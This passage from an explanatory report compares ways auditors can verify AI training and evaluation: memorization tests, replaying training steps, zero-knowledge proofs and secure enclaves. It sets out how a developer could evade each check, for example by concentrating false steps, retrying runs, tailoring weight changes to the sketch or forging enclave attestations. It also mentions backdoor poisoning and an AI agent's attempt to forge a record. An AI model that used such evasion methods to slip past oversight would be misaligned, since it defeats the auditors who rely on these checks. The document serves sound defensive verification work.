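A similar test puts an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer could have skipped. The auditor measures how much the advantage grew on texts the model has never seen, and finds the level that 10% of them fall below. If the developer had skipped all of the listed texts, about 10% of them would also fall below that level. If only 3% do, the developer skipped at most about 30% of the listed texts.

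Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also used checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models with a published data order. The memory effect appeared in both and was clearer in larger models, though weaker near the end of training. The tests detected a record that joined two separate runs. With a sample of 1% of the data, they also detected invented checkpoints and cases where someone had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data. At that sampling rate, the tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the training run, not counting any replay.

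Memory tests can't detect added data, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to try. When the researchers secretly added 5% program code to one segment's data, the tests did not detect it. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating it confirmed that the listed data could not account for the result. But Choi and colleagues say that a developer who added a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection. An auditor who repeated one of the 18 segments at random would have only a 1 in 18 chance of finding a single false one, and would need nearly 6% of the computation used for the whole training run. The method therefore can't yet catch most copyright violations, or the small amounts of data that can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

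### Replaying steps during the run

The newest scheme checks single steps during training. Liu and Sharma (2026) designed it in *Training Witnesses* to make published machine-learning results easier to trust, but an auditor could use it too. For each step, a checking program on the developer's own machines does the following:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state, and a hash of the data batch.
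2. The developer's software carries out the step, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The program hashes what it has recorded together with a secret, and treats the result as a random draw that selects 1% of steps for replay.
4. If the draw selects this step, the program restores the earlier weights and optimizer state, runs the declared training code on the recorded data, and compares the results.
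5. The program signs the entry, which includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter or remove an entry without breaking the chain.

The program uses each signing key once, then derives the next key from it with a hash that is practically impossible to reverse. Someone who steals a key therefore cannot use it to rewrite earlier entries.

The developer has to commit to the outcome of each step before anyone knows whether the program will replay it. Afterwards the auditor checks the signatures and hashes, and confirms that the fingerprints at the end of each step match those at the start of the next. The auditor needs the starting and final weights to tie them to the record, so the scheme suits open models or an auditor who is allowed to see the weights. The auditor doesn't need the training data or hardware like the developer's. Differences between types of GPU don't affect the replay,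 because it runs on the chips that carried out the original step.

An auditor who has a particular document can look for it in the record, which contains a hash of every fixed-length stretch of text. If the record is genuine and none of the hashes match, the developer did not train on the document, at least not word for word.

The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute. It also has to tolerate small rounding differences, because the auditor will recompute it for the final weights on other hardware, so hashing the whole file won't work. Liu and Sharma use a *sketch*, which multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed lists of random numbers and keeps only the totals.

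For example, say a row has four weights and the sketch keeps two totals. One is the plain sum, and the other is a sum in which the second weight counts double, the third triple and the fourth quadruple. Changing only one or two weights always alters at least one total, but raising the first weight by 1, lowering the second by 2 and raising the third by 1 leaves both the same. In general, if the sketch keeps *l* totals for each row, a change to a row has to alter at least *l* + 1 of its weights to go undetected.

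Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest model, trained on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Most of the extra time is spent copying the optimizer state and writing the record. Shavit expected developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. On a $100 million training run, a 19% overhead would cost $19 million, more than Brundage and colleagues expect a year of their strictest audit to cost. The percentage could be lower for such a run, because the system can copy data while the chips are waiting for one another, but nobody has tried it at that scale.

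### How many false steps a replay catches

Suppose the program replays each step with probability *p*, and a replay always exposes a false step. Then *k* false steps all go undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table gives the chance of catching at least one.

| False steps in the run | 0.1% of steps replayed | 1% replayed | 10% replayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
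| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The chance of catching a false step depends on the number of false steps, not their share of the run. If 500 steps in a million-step run are false, replaying 1% of the steps would almost certainly catch at least one, even though only 0.05% of the steps are false.

Repeating parts of a run works well against a developer who trains at length on undeclared data, but poorly against one who needs only a few steps. A single step can cover a lot of text. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, each step processed about 490,000 tokens, enough for several novels. Repeating more steps helps little, because an auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching one false step has to repeat 95% of the training. An auditor who must rule out even one false step needs a cryptographic proof of every step, which takes far more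 computation.

Liu and Sharma's experiments closely match this arithmetic. They added, removed and swapped training data throughout a run, and at a 1% replay rate the system was nearly certain to detect changes in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But they spread the changes evenly, and a developer who packed the same amount of data into fewer steps would have a better chance of avoiding detection.

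The arithmetic also assumes that the developer gets one attempt. A developer who learns that a replay has exposed its cheating could abandon the run and start again. Liu and Sharma therefore have the auditor register each attempt and treat an abandoned one as a failure. This rule is essential because a run with 100 false steps escapes detection 37% of the time, so a developer who could retry freely would need fewer than three attempts on average. Liu and Sharma's own estimate, 100 full training runs, is too high.

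### The guarantee and the working version

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the table, because it also covers a developer who tailors its changes to the sketch. A replay compares the optimizer states in full, but it compares the weights only through the sketch and one weight chosen at random. Let *N* be the number of weights in the model and *g* the smallest number that a change can touch without altering the sketch. Liu and Sharma prove that, apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, a record with *k* false steps passes with probability at most

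(1 − *pg*/*N*)^*k*

If the model has 2 billion weights and *g* is 100 (a made-up but plausible figure), replaying 1% of steps guarantees about a 1 in 4 million chance of catching 500 false steps, compared with 99.3% in the table.

Few real cases would be nearly that bad. Training on undeclared text normally changes nearly all the weights and usually the optimizer state too, so a replay should expose it. Liu and Sharma also tried to change how a model with 100 million weights responds to chosen texts without changing the sketch. The sketch detected every attempt they report, and the harder they tried to match it, the less they could change the model's responses without damaging the rest of its behavior. This is good evidence that one way of cheating fails, but it doesn't close the gap in the proof.

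The table and the formal guarantee both depend on the checking program working properly on a machine that the developer controls. In the formal version, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that can prove it ran a given program correctly, could ensure this. For the version they built and timed, Liu and Sharma used a faster method, so the 19% overhead doesn't include the time such proofs would take. This method relies on an obfuscated program, whose code is deliberately hard to read and contains hidden cryptographic keys. They assume that the developer can't imitate the program, extract its code, or modify it without spoiling the record. A developer who could do any of these might be able to produce a valid record of training that never took place.

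That is a lot to assume about an adversarial developer. The checking program shares some of its working environment with the developer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against interference as "best-effort". They did not commission a professional security audit, but they had an AI agent running Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, try to produce a convincing false record. It had not succeeded after eight hours. A leading developer could spend months trying with stronger models.

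The working version therefore seems adequate for Liu and Sharma's purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, where few people would go to that much trouble. An auditor of a leading developer would need to move the checking program somewhere the developer can't tamper with it, such as a secure enclave.

### Reinforcement learning and dishonest code

Witnesses does not check the starting weights, so that it also works when somebody retrains an existing model. A developer could therefore train a model on undeclared data first, then start the declared run from that model and keep a perfect record from there. Jia and colleagues would require a record for the starting model, and for any model before that, back to a random start. For a model trained from scratch, the auditor could require the developer to generate the starting weights from the seed that Choi and colleagues derive from the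 dataset.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. The data don't exist until the model has produced them, so the developer can't commit to them at the start or compute a seed from them. Shavit leaves this problem open, as do Choi and colleagues. The gap is serious because one of the rules Shavit would like to enforce is a limit on using reinforcement learning to train models to write code.

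Witnesses doesn't need the data in advance, because it records each batch as the developer uses it. But a replay would show only that the recorded attempts and scores led to the new weights. The attempts could have come from a different model, or the developer could have altered the scores. An auditor might be able to check the attempts with the token-by-token method of Karvonen and colleagues, using the weights from that moment in the run. The auditor would also have to repeat the scoring, which may be impossible if the task involved a live website that has since changed. Liu and Sharma tested only ordinary training on text.

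A more basic limitation of replay checks is that they use the developer's own training code. If the developer has hidden something in the code, the replay will reproduce its effects and the results will match. For example, the code could contain undeclared training data. Liu and Sharma address this by measuring the size of the compiled code, since a small program can't contain a large dataset. But even a short program can include a rule that treats certain data differently, and their scheme gives the auditor only a hash of the code. To check for such rules, an auditor has to read the code or test it inside a cluster like the one Shavit proposes.

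The developer could also design the data to pass the check while hiding what it was really doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how rival governments could check each other's AI development, lists tests for deceptive code and data of this kind among the problems researchers still have to solve. A successful replay is good evidence that the declared code and data produced the weights, but until those tests exist, the auditor still has to judge whether the code and data are what they appear to be.

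## Zero-knowledge proofs of training steps

An auditor who replays 1% of a training run will usually miss a single false step, and most replay schemes need the auditor, or a machine the auditor trusts, to handle the training data. A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step without revealing the data or the weights to the auditor. The developer uses sumcheck and lookup tables to prove that the weight updates were calculated correctly, just as they are used to prove that a model produced a given answer.

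*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel et al., 2023) treats training as a public procedure that takes in a dataset and random numbers and outputs a model. The developer commits to the data and random numbers, trains the model, and sends the auditor a commitment to the weights, with a proof that the weights are exactly what the procedure produces from the committed inputs. A developer who commits to any other weights has a negligible chance of passing.

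The auditor has to know the training procedure, including the model's architecture, the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Some developers would consider these details trade secrets. Training also uses random numbers, which can decide the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer that chooses these numbers could train the model a hundred times and provide a proof only for the run it liked best. Garg and colleagues note that the auditor can supply the random numbers instead.

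### What training adds to the proof

Take a model with a single weight, 2, which multiplies its input by that weight. The next training example has the input 3 and the correct answer 5. The model predicts 6, which is 1 too high. Multiplying the error by the input gives 3, the gradient, which measures how the error responds to the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. A proof of this step has to establish five things:

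1. The old weight, 2, is the one the previous step ended with.
2. The example is in the committed dataset, and the sampling rule selects it for this step.
3. The model's prediction is 6 (the forward pass).
4. The gradient is 3 (the backward pass).
5. The new weight is 1.7 (the update), and the developer has committed to it for the next step.

A proof of a model's answer covers only the forward pass, with fixed weights. A proof of a training step must also cover the backward pass, which in a large model works through the layers in reverse and reuses the activations from the forward pass. This requires extra lookup tables for the slopes of the nonlinear functions. The weight update is also harder to prove than in the example. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight and divides by a square root, and the proof has to carry those averages from one step to the next.

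For the second item, the developer can commit to the dataset with a *Merkle tree*. The developer hashes every example, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains. To show that an example belongs to a set of 200,000, the developer needs only about 18 other hashes, one per level of the tree. It can also prove in zero knowledge that such hashes exist, without revealing which example it used.

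Rounding causes more trouble when proving training than when proving a single answer. The proof covers whole-number arithmetic, and the small differences from the arithmetic normally used in training grow over thousands of steps, so the proved weights would drift from those of a normal run. The developer therefore has to train in the proof's arithmetic and deploy the resulting model.

Thousands of steps would also produce thousands of proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with *recursion*. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can prove that it did the check correctly. Each proof after the first shows that its own step is correct and that the previous proof passed its check, so the last proof covers the whole run. In the paper's system, Kaizen, that proof is 1.36 megabytes and the auditor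 can check it in about a tenth of a second, however long the run was. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop training.

### The first systems

Garg and colleagues built a proof for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature of the data one weight. They used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Ordinary training took about 1 second, or 11.5 seconds in the proof's arithmetic. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for checks on the data, which the developer can reuse if it trains another model on the same records. In total, this was about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training, not counting a preparatory phase that they did not time. Their method uses hash functions instead of elliptic curves, which looks like a better choice after the cryptographic findings of December 2026.

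The first proofs for neural networks differed widely in speed. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second for each update of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. Kaizen took 22 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image classifier of the same size, and Liang and colleagues cite a later figure of about 15 minutes. VGG-11 applies each filter at many positions in an image, so it does far more arithmetic per weight, and Kaizen's use of recursion adds further computation. At 15 minutes per update and 16 images per batch, one pass through 50,000 images would take about a month.

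ZkAudit, another system from 2024, lets outsiders ask questions about a model's training data and weights after the developer has proved how the model was trained. The developer publishes commitments to the data and weights, with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. An outsider can then request any agreed calculation on either, and the developer returns the result with a second proof. For example, a photographer could ask whether any training image closely matches a certain photograph. The developer can't leave matching images out of the search, because they are in the committed dataset. ZkAudit handles image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

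Another use is checking that a developer trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. In each step, the developer calculates a separate gradient for every example, shrinks any that is longer than a set limit, and adds random noise to the total. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Noise usually makes a model less accurate, so a developer has a reason to skip it, and an auditor can't tell from the finished weights whether it did.

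A proof can show that the developer carried out both operations, but the noise has to be truly random. A developer who picks the noise can pick zeros, and an auditor who picks it could subtract it and undo the protection. To prevent both, the noise can be generated from two random numbers, one from each party, with the developer committing to its number before it sees the auditor's.

These proofs take a lot of computation because they must handle every example separately. Liang and colleagues cite about 100 hours for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Xia and colleagues list a newer system, VeriDP, at 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example for networks of up to 11.2 million weights, with memory as the main limit.

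### Fine-tuning a language model

The systems for language models prove fine-tuning, and they save work by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, the addition is the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together have only 65,536 weights. The developer can commit to the frozen weights once and reuse that commitment at every step.

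*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system since renamed VeriLoRA. It reports that, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one training step took 122 to 249 seconds and checking the proof took under 4 seconds. Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and a simple update, but not the choice of data.

At 200 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days on one processor. Renting it at $2.50 an hour would cost about $1,400. But each step here uses only one training example. With 64 examples per step, a common batch size, the same processor would need about four years. Once the developer has recorded the weights at each step, it can prove different steps on different machines, so 64 processors could finish in 23 days for about $89,000.

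Xia and colleagues ran the VeriLoRA code themselves and found that the time depends heavily on the length of the text.

| Tokens in the example | 7 billion weights: proving | Checking | 13 billion weights: proving | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 38 s | 12 s | 45 s | 13 s |
| 512 | 76 s | 18 s | 95 s | 20 s |
| 2,048 | 253 s | 40 s | 327 s | 47 s |

VeriLoRA doesn't use recursion, so an auditor who needed 40 seconds per step would spend more than four days checking 10,000 steps.

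The proving times also look too short for a whole step. A fine-tuning proof includes a forward pass, and zkLLM takes about 25.5 minutes to prove the forward pass alone for all 32 layers of a 7-billion-weight model. Yet Xia and colleagues measured only about four minutes for a complete fine-tuning step on text of the same length. They also reported that proving a step took 11,100 times as long as running it, which implies that the step itself ran in 0.023 seconds. That processor would need at least 0.18 seconds to do the arithmetic for 32 layers, even at its top rated speed.

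Both discrepancies would disappear if the timings covered a single layer. This is an inference, and both Liao et al. and Xia et al. present the figures as times for a whole step. If the timings do cover only one layer, the 23 days in the example become about two years.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proves more of the training process. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the settings and a Merkle tree of the data, with each example labeled by source and license. Each step's proof shows that the batch came from the tree and that the developer applied AdamW correctly. The developer can also prove that it kept within quotas, such as 600 medical examples per pass, without revealing which examples it used. When the researchers altered the learning rate during a run, the proof failed.

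Recursion then combines the proofs of the steps into one 4.1-megabyte proof that a laptop can check in 0.18 seconds. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 at rank 16, using two to four processors. At rank 8, 10,000 steps would take about two days, and combining their proofs took another 8.7 minutes.

These timings need caution and are less convincing than the design. Xia and colleagues could find no model size to go with them. Doubling the rank nearly doubled the time, although at these ranks the added matrices are a tiny part of the model. If the proof covered every calculation in the frozen layers, those calculations should take most of the time and the rank should hardly matter. The number of steps is also odd, since 200,000 examples in batches of 64 make 3,125 steps per pass, but the results refer to 10,000.

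The proof accepts any update within a set margin of the correct one, to allow for approximations. An adversarial developer might push the weights slightly in a chosen direction at every step, within that margin. A small margin makes this harder, but an auditor should ask how far 10,000 such pushes could move the model.

### Why pretraining remains out of reach

Pretraining, the long first stage that teaches a model language in general, takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues cite a reported overhead of about 1,000 times the original step for a fine-tuning proof, but they measured 5,000 to 11,100 times for the 7-billion-weight model. At 1,000 times, proving a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion.

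Pretraining also lacks the savings from frozen weights, because every weight changes at every step and the developer has to commit to all of them again. Liao and colleagues needed 156 seconds to commit to their smallest model, which has 3 billion weights. Doing that for 100,000 steps would take about 180 days on one processor, before any proving. Reinforcement learning would be harder still to prove, because the proof would also have to cover every token the model generated and how the developer's software scored it.

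Better hardware could speed up these proofs. Many proof systems use numbers about 255 bits long, while AI chips get their speed from multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, so one multiplication in the proof becomes many on the chip. Xia and colleagues list one design that adapts a GPU's fast matrix units to this arithmetic and runs 36 times faster than an ordinary GPU version. Using smaller numbers in the proof also helps, as in Sable. The developer could save more computation by training the model in whole numbers from the start, since ordinary training would then produce most of the values the proof needs, but whether models train well that way is an open question.

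Making commitments faster would speed up the complete proof by a much smaller factor. One specialized chip design made commitments up to 264 times faster than software on an ordinary processor, but the complete proof only 3.85 times faster. In the VeriLoRA measurements for 7 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, opening commitments took 26% of the proving time. Even if that step took no time, the proof would be only about 1.35 times faster. Lookups took 27–39% of the time across the VeriLoRA tests, and none of the 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed focuses on them.

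A proof can run only if the processor has enough memory. Proving a step for the 13-billion-weight model took about 56 gigabytes, so the proof could not run on a 40-gigabyte processor but finished on an 80-gigabyte one. Moving data took at most 8% of the time where Xia and colleagues measured it, so larger memory would mainly allow proofs about larger models rather than make proofs much faster. Even if the whole proof became 36 times faster, the $100 million run would still cost almost $3 billion to prove.

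A developer can use less compute by committing to every step but proving only a random sample, as in a replay check. If each proof takes 1,000 times as much compute as the step it proves, proving 100 steps of a million-step run would add about 10% to the run's compute. This check would have a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 3% of the steps, and the auditor would never see the data. But it would usually miss a developer who falsified only a few steps, and it would still require a fast way to commit to all the weights a million times. Those commitments should take much less compute for LoRA fine-tuning, which changes only the small matrices.

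### What a valid proof omits

A proof of training takes the committed data as given. A developer that stole medical records could commit to them and prove that it trained on them correctly. The labels in Akgül and colleagues' tree don't prevent this, because the developer writes them, and a false label, such as one saying that a book is out of copyright, can be hashed just like a true one.

Outside evidence can support part of the claim. A publisher could sign the files it licenses, and the proof could require a valid signature for each one. Some tools can also show that a file came from a particular website. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tools show where data came from, not whether the data are true. The auditor still has to decide which publishers and websites to believe.

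Keeping the data secret also makes it harder for the auditor to notice things nobody thought to ask about. An auditor who reads a sample of training examples may notice, for example, that hundreds of documents contain the same strange phrase. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor learns only the answers to the questions in the agreed procedure.

Like a replay check, a fine-tuning proof does not show how the developer made the starting model. If that model is public, the auditor can compare its hash with the one in the proof and study the model separately.

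The proof also doesn't show that customers use the resulting model, or that the developer didn't train another. A developer could prove every step of training one model only on licensed books, and train a second on pirated books without making any cryptographic commitments.

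## Running audits inside secure enclaves

A secure enclave can hide the test questions from the developer, which a zero-knowledge proof can't do, and it runs the test at close to normal speed. But the auditor has to trust the hardware and anyone with physical access to the machine.

### An enclave audit, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a full procedure and built a prototype on Amazon's cloud. The audit goes as follows.

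1. The enclave starts from an agreed software image. As the firmware and software load, the hardware measures them by computing their hashes.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurements and the public key, while the private key stays inside.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the measurements with those of the agreed image. If they match, only the agreed software can decrypt what they send.
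4. The developer encrypts its weights and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring code.
5. The enclave decrypts and hashes both uploads, then runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops hostile code in either upload from interfering with the rest of the software.
6. The hardware signs a statement that ties the hashes of the weights and the test to the score. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.

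The published pseudocode leaves the score out of that last statement, although the text includes it. This looks like a mistake, but an auditor should check that the signature in any real system covers the score. Otherwise, the signature would still be valid if someone changed the score.

The measurements in step 3 help only someone who knows what the measured program does. Schnabl and colleagues therefore publish the software image and its build scripts so that anyone can rebuild the image and compare the hash, though someone still has to read the code.

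The developer never sees the questions, so the auditor can reuse them, unlike with zkLLMPoT. The developer also needs protection from the auditor, whose scoring code handles the decrypted weights. The enclave therefore releases only one overall result. If that result is an 8-byte number, malicious scoring code could leak at most 8 bytes of a 15-gigabyte model through it.

A customer can later check that the audited model is the one answering. A new enclave fetches the signed audit result from the log, and the developer loads its model into the enclave. If the model's hash differs from the audited model's hash, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, the customer sends an encrypted question and gets back an answer with a signed statement covering the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit score. A customer who receives a dangerous answer can show this statement to a regulator as evidence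 that the audit missed something.

### Security goals and adversaries

Schnabl and colleagues set six goals for the design.

| Goal | What it means | How the design pursues it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model verifiability | The result identifies the exact weights and code | Hashes in the signed statement |
| Audit verifiability | The result identifies the exact version of the test | Hashes in the signed statement |
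| Confidentiality | Neither the weights nor the test leaks | Encryption with keys that exist only inside the enclave |
| Transparency | Anyone can inspect the testing software | A published image, build scripts and log |
| Statelessness | Nothing carries over between sessions | A fresh enclave each time, with empty memory and no permanent storage |
| Output verifiability | A customer can tell which model answered | A signed statement with every answer |

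Schnabl and colleagues consider two adversaries. One controls the network and can intercept, alter or forge messages. The other controls the machine and can copy its memory, return it to an earlier state, or watch side channels, which are indirect signs of what a chip is doing, such as its timing. They exclude an adversary who only blocks the audit, and acknowledge that customers could still copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions.

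The case for running audits inside secure enclaves includes the claim that isolation and memory encryption keep even a physical attacker from reading data in use. This claim is the weakest part of the case, and it matters most when the developer owns the machine.

### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three tests. Amazon's enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran on ordinary processor cores.

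| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, four cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

At Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. They put the cost at 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for ordinary cores without an enclave. The enclave doubled the cost of using ordinary cores because it needed a larger rented machine, and the rest of the gap comes from not using a GPU. The enclave made the model only about 10% slower than it was on the same number of ordinary cores.

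Even so, the absolute cost is small. A test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $29 in the enclave and take just over three days. The GPU would finish it in about 40 minutes for 60 cents.

A bigger concern is that the researchers shrank the model to fit the enclave's limited memory, storing each weight in 4 bits. The shrunken model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit version on the GPU scored 58.9%, although some of the gap comes from other settings. A developer can use a first enclave to certify that the small model came from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. An adversarial developer could look for weights that behave well only after shrinking. The auditor should test the version that customers use, which requires an enclave with a GPU.

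### Attesting data and training

An enclave can also attest to how a developer made a model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system that does this on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU in their protected modes. It covers preparing data, training, fine-tuning, shrinking and testing a model, and using it to answer questions. For each task, the hardware signs a statement containing hashes of the inputs and outputs. The hash of a fine-tuned model should therefore reappear in the statement for its test, which lets an auditor follow the model from its dataset to its score without seeing the data or the weights.

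Large datasets don't fit in the enclave's memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could change a record after the enclave has checked it. To detect this, the system hashes each record when it is used. Because training reads records in random order, the system combines the hashes by multiplying them modulo a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. For example, if three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6. Replacing the 5 with a 4 gives 84, which leaves a remainder of 7. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, so the operator can't substitute record 9 when the enclave requests record 4.

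Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% overhead for common tasks, but they calculate the added time as a share of the new total, which makes the overhead look smaller. The table instead gives the increase over the same task in an enclave without these checks.

| Task | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on outside disk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing 1% of a collection of books | 0.4% | 60% |
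| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 on MMLU | 2.6% | 12.6% |

Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the task, so the percentage overhead is high only for quick tasks. For the same reason, attesting a single answer from Llama 3.1 raised the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, most of it spent hashing the weights, while attesting a session of 50 questions made it only 13% longer.

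These overheads are tiny compared with those of a zero-knowledge proof of training. But the researchers trained only one model from scratch, GPT-2, on a single GPU, and they leave training across several machines to future work.

### Trials between organizations

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested whether two organizations could agree on an enclave audit in practice. Its partners were Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes the trial, which used harmless stand-ins for the secrets. GPT-2 replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the Institute's test.

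Each side first published a fake version of its asset with the same format as the real one. A researcher wrote the test code against the fakes, both organizations reviewed and signed it, and an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud then ran it on the actual files. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and computing the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what to run. Reaching agreement would presumably take much longer with a real test and a cautious legal department.

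The reviewers could also see the model's architecture, which a developer might want to hide. Participants had to check technical details and asked for something simpler, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, this trial took place in 2024 and did not protect anything confidential. The first trials to protect confidential material came in 2026, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced tests of its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested the model with private prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. It also reports that Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content. Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the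 answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

### Faster chips, and more than one of them

Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. The overhead is far lower on recent hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and ordinary runs on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid both work at the company Confidential.ai.

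| Workload | GPUs | Slowdown in protected mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering, 8-billion-weight model, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Answering, 72-billion-weight model, modified software | 1 | Usually under 1% |
| Answering at length, 229-billion-weight model | 4 | 1.5% |
| Answering at length, 229-billion-weight model | 8 | About 3% |
| Answering briefly, 229-billion-weight model | 8 | 14% |
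| Training, models with 41–43 billion weights | 8 | 10–13% |

Most of the slowdown from running a single GPU in protected mode comes from software. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. One common program sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Another program made the GPU wait while the system copied out each token. Bundling the commands and copying tokens in the background removed nearly all of the slowdown. When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the traffic between them, and better software can't entirely remove the slowdown this causes.

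*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured a larger loss, 35–63% of throughput, on one H200, an earlier Nvidia chip. The loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests together, as one would expect if much of it was a fixed overhead per command. The prompts and answers were also short, at 128 tokens each. Many audits use multiple-choice questions, which need even shorter answers, so an auditor should expect figures nearer the top of these ranges than the 1–3% that Asad and Grunseid emphasize. Even a 63% loss is acceptable for a test that runs once.

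Asad and Grunseid's measurements show that eight B200s in one machine can now work together in protected mode. Their combined memory of about 1.5 terabytes could hold a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each, so an auditor could test many leading models in one protected machine. These results correct a common claim that GPU enclaves don't yet support work on several processors and are therefore better suited to small checks. Ansari's hardware paper, from April 2026, repeats the claim from an earlier source, which added that Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would support such work.

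Ansari is still right about large training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of chips in many machines. In protected mode, a GPU can't exchange data directly with the network, so the data must pass through the ordinary processors on both sides, over a connection that Asad and Grunseid found to be about 15 times slower than normal. They did not measure the effect on work spread across machines. Trask and colleagues add that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could leak information about the model. An enclave could protect the checking program that Liu and Sharma designed for training records, but for now only for runs that fit on one machine.

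Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and took the protection itself for granted.

### When the developer owns the building

Commercial enclaves mainly defend against hostile software. A hospital that rents a cloud computer wants to keep its records from other customers and from the cloud company's own programs, but it usually trusts the company to control physical access to the machine. Even the defense against software depends on careful configuration. Schambach and colleagues point out that in common cloud setups, an administrator can still get into the protected machine unless its owner takes extra precautions.

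Intel and AMD, whose chips provide many of these enclaves, consider physical attacks out of scope. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude both physical attacks and side channels. They used an automated prover to check that an attacker who controls the host's software can't forge a statement, but the result assumes that the chips keep their keys secret. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that researchers with physical access to current server chips obtained the keys that sign attestations, so an auditor can no longer rely on that assumption.

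Anyone who has an enclave's signing key can sign a statement that the agreed program gave a score of 5%, whether or not it ran. The auditor's check passes because the signature is genuine. The auditor may also mistake an ordinary computer for an enclave and send it the secret questions, which the developer can then read. An attestation is therefore weak evidence if an adversarial developer has had unsupervised access to the machine.

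This undermines the claim by Trask and colleagues that nobody has to trust the enclave's host. It also affects the Gemini trials, which ran on Google's own cloud, so Google controlled the building where its own model was tested. Nothing suggests that Google interfered, and the trials still protected the prompts better than sending them to Google in the ordinary way. But an auditor who suspected Google of deception would be relying on Google's own physical security.

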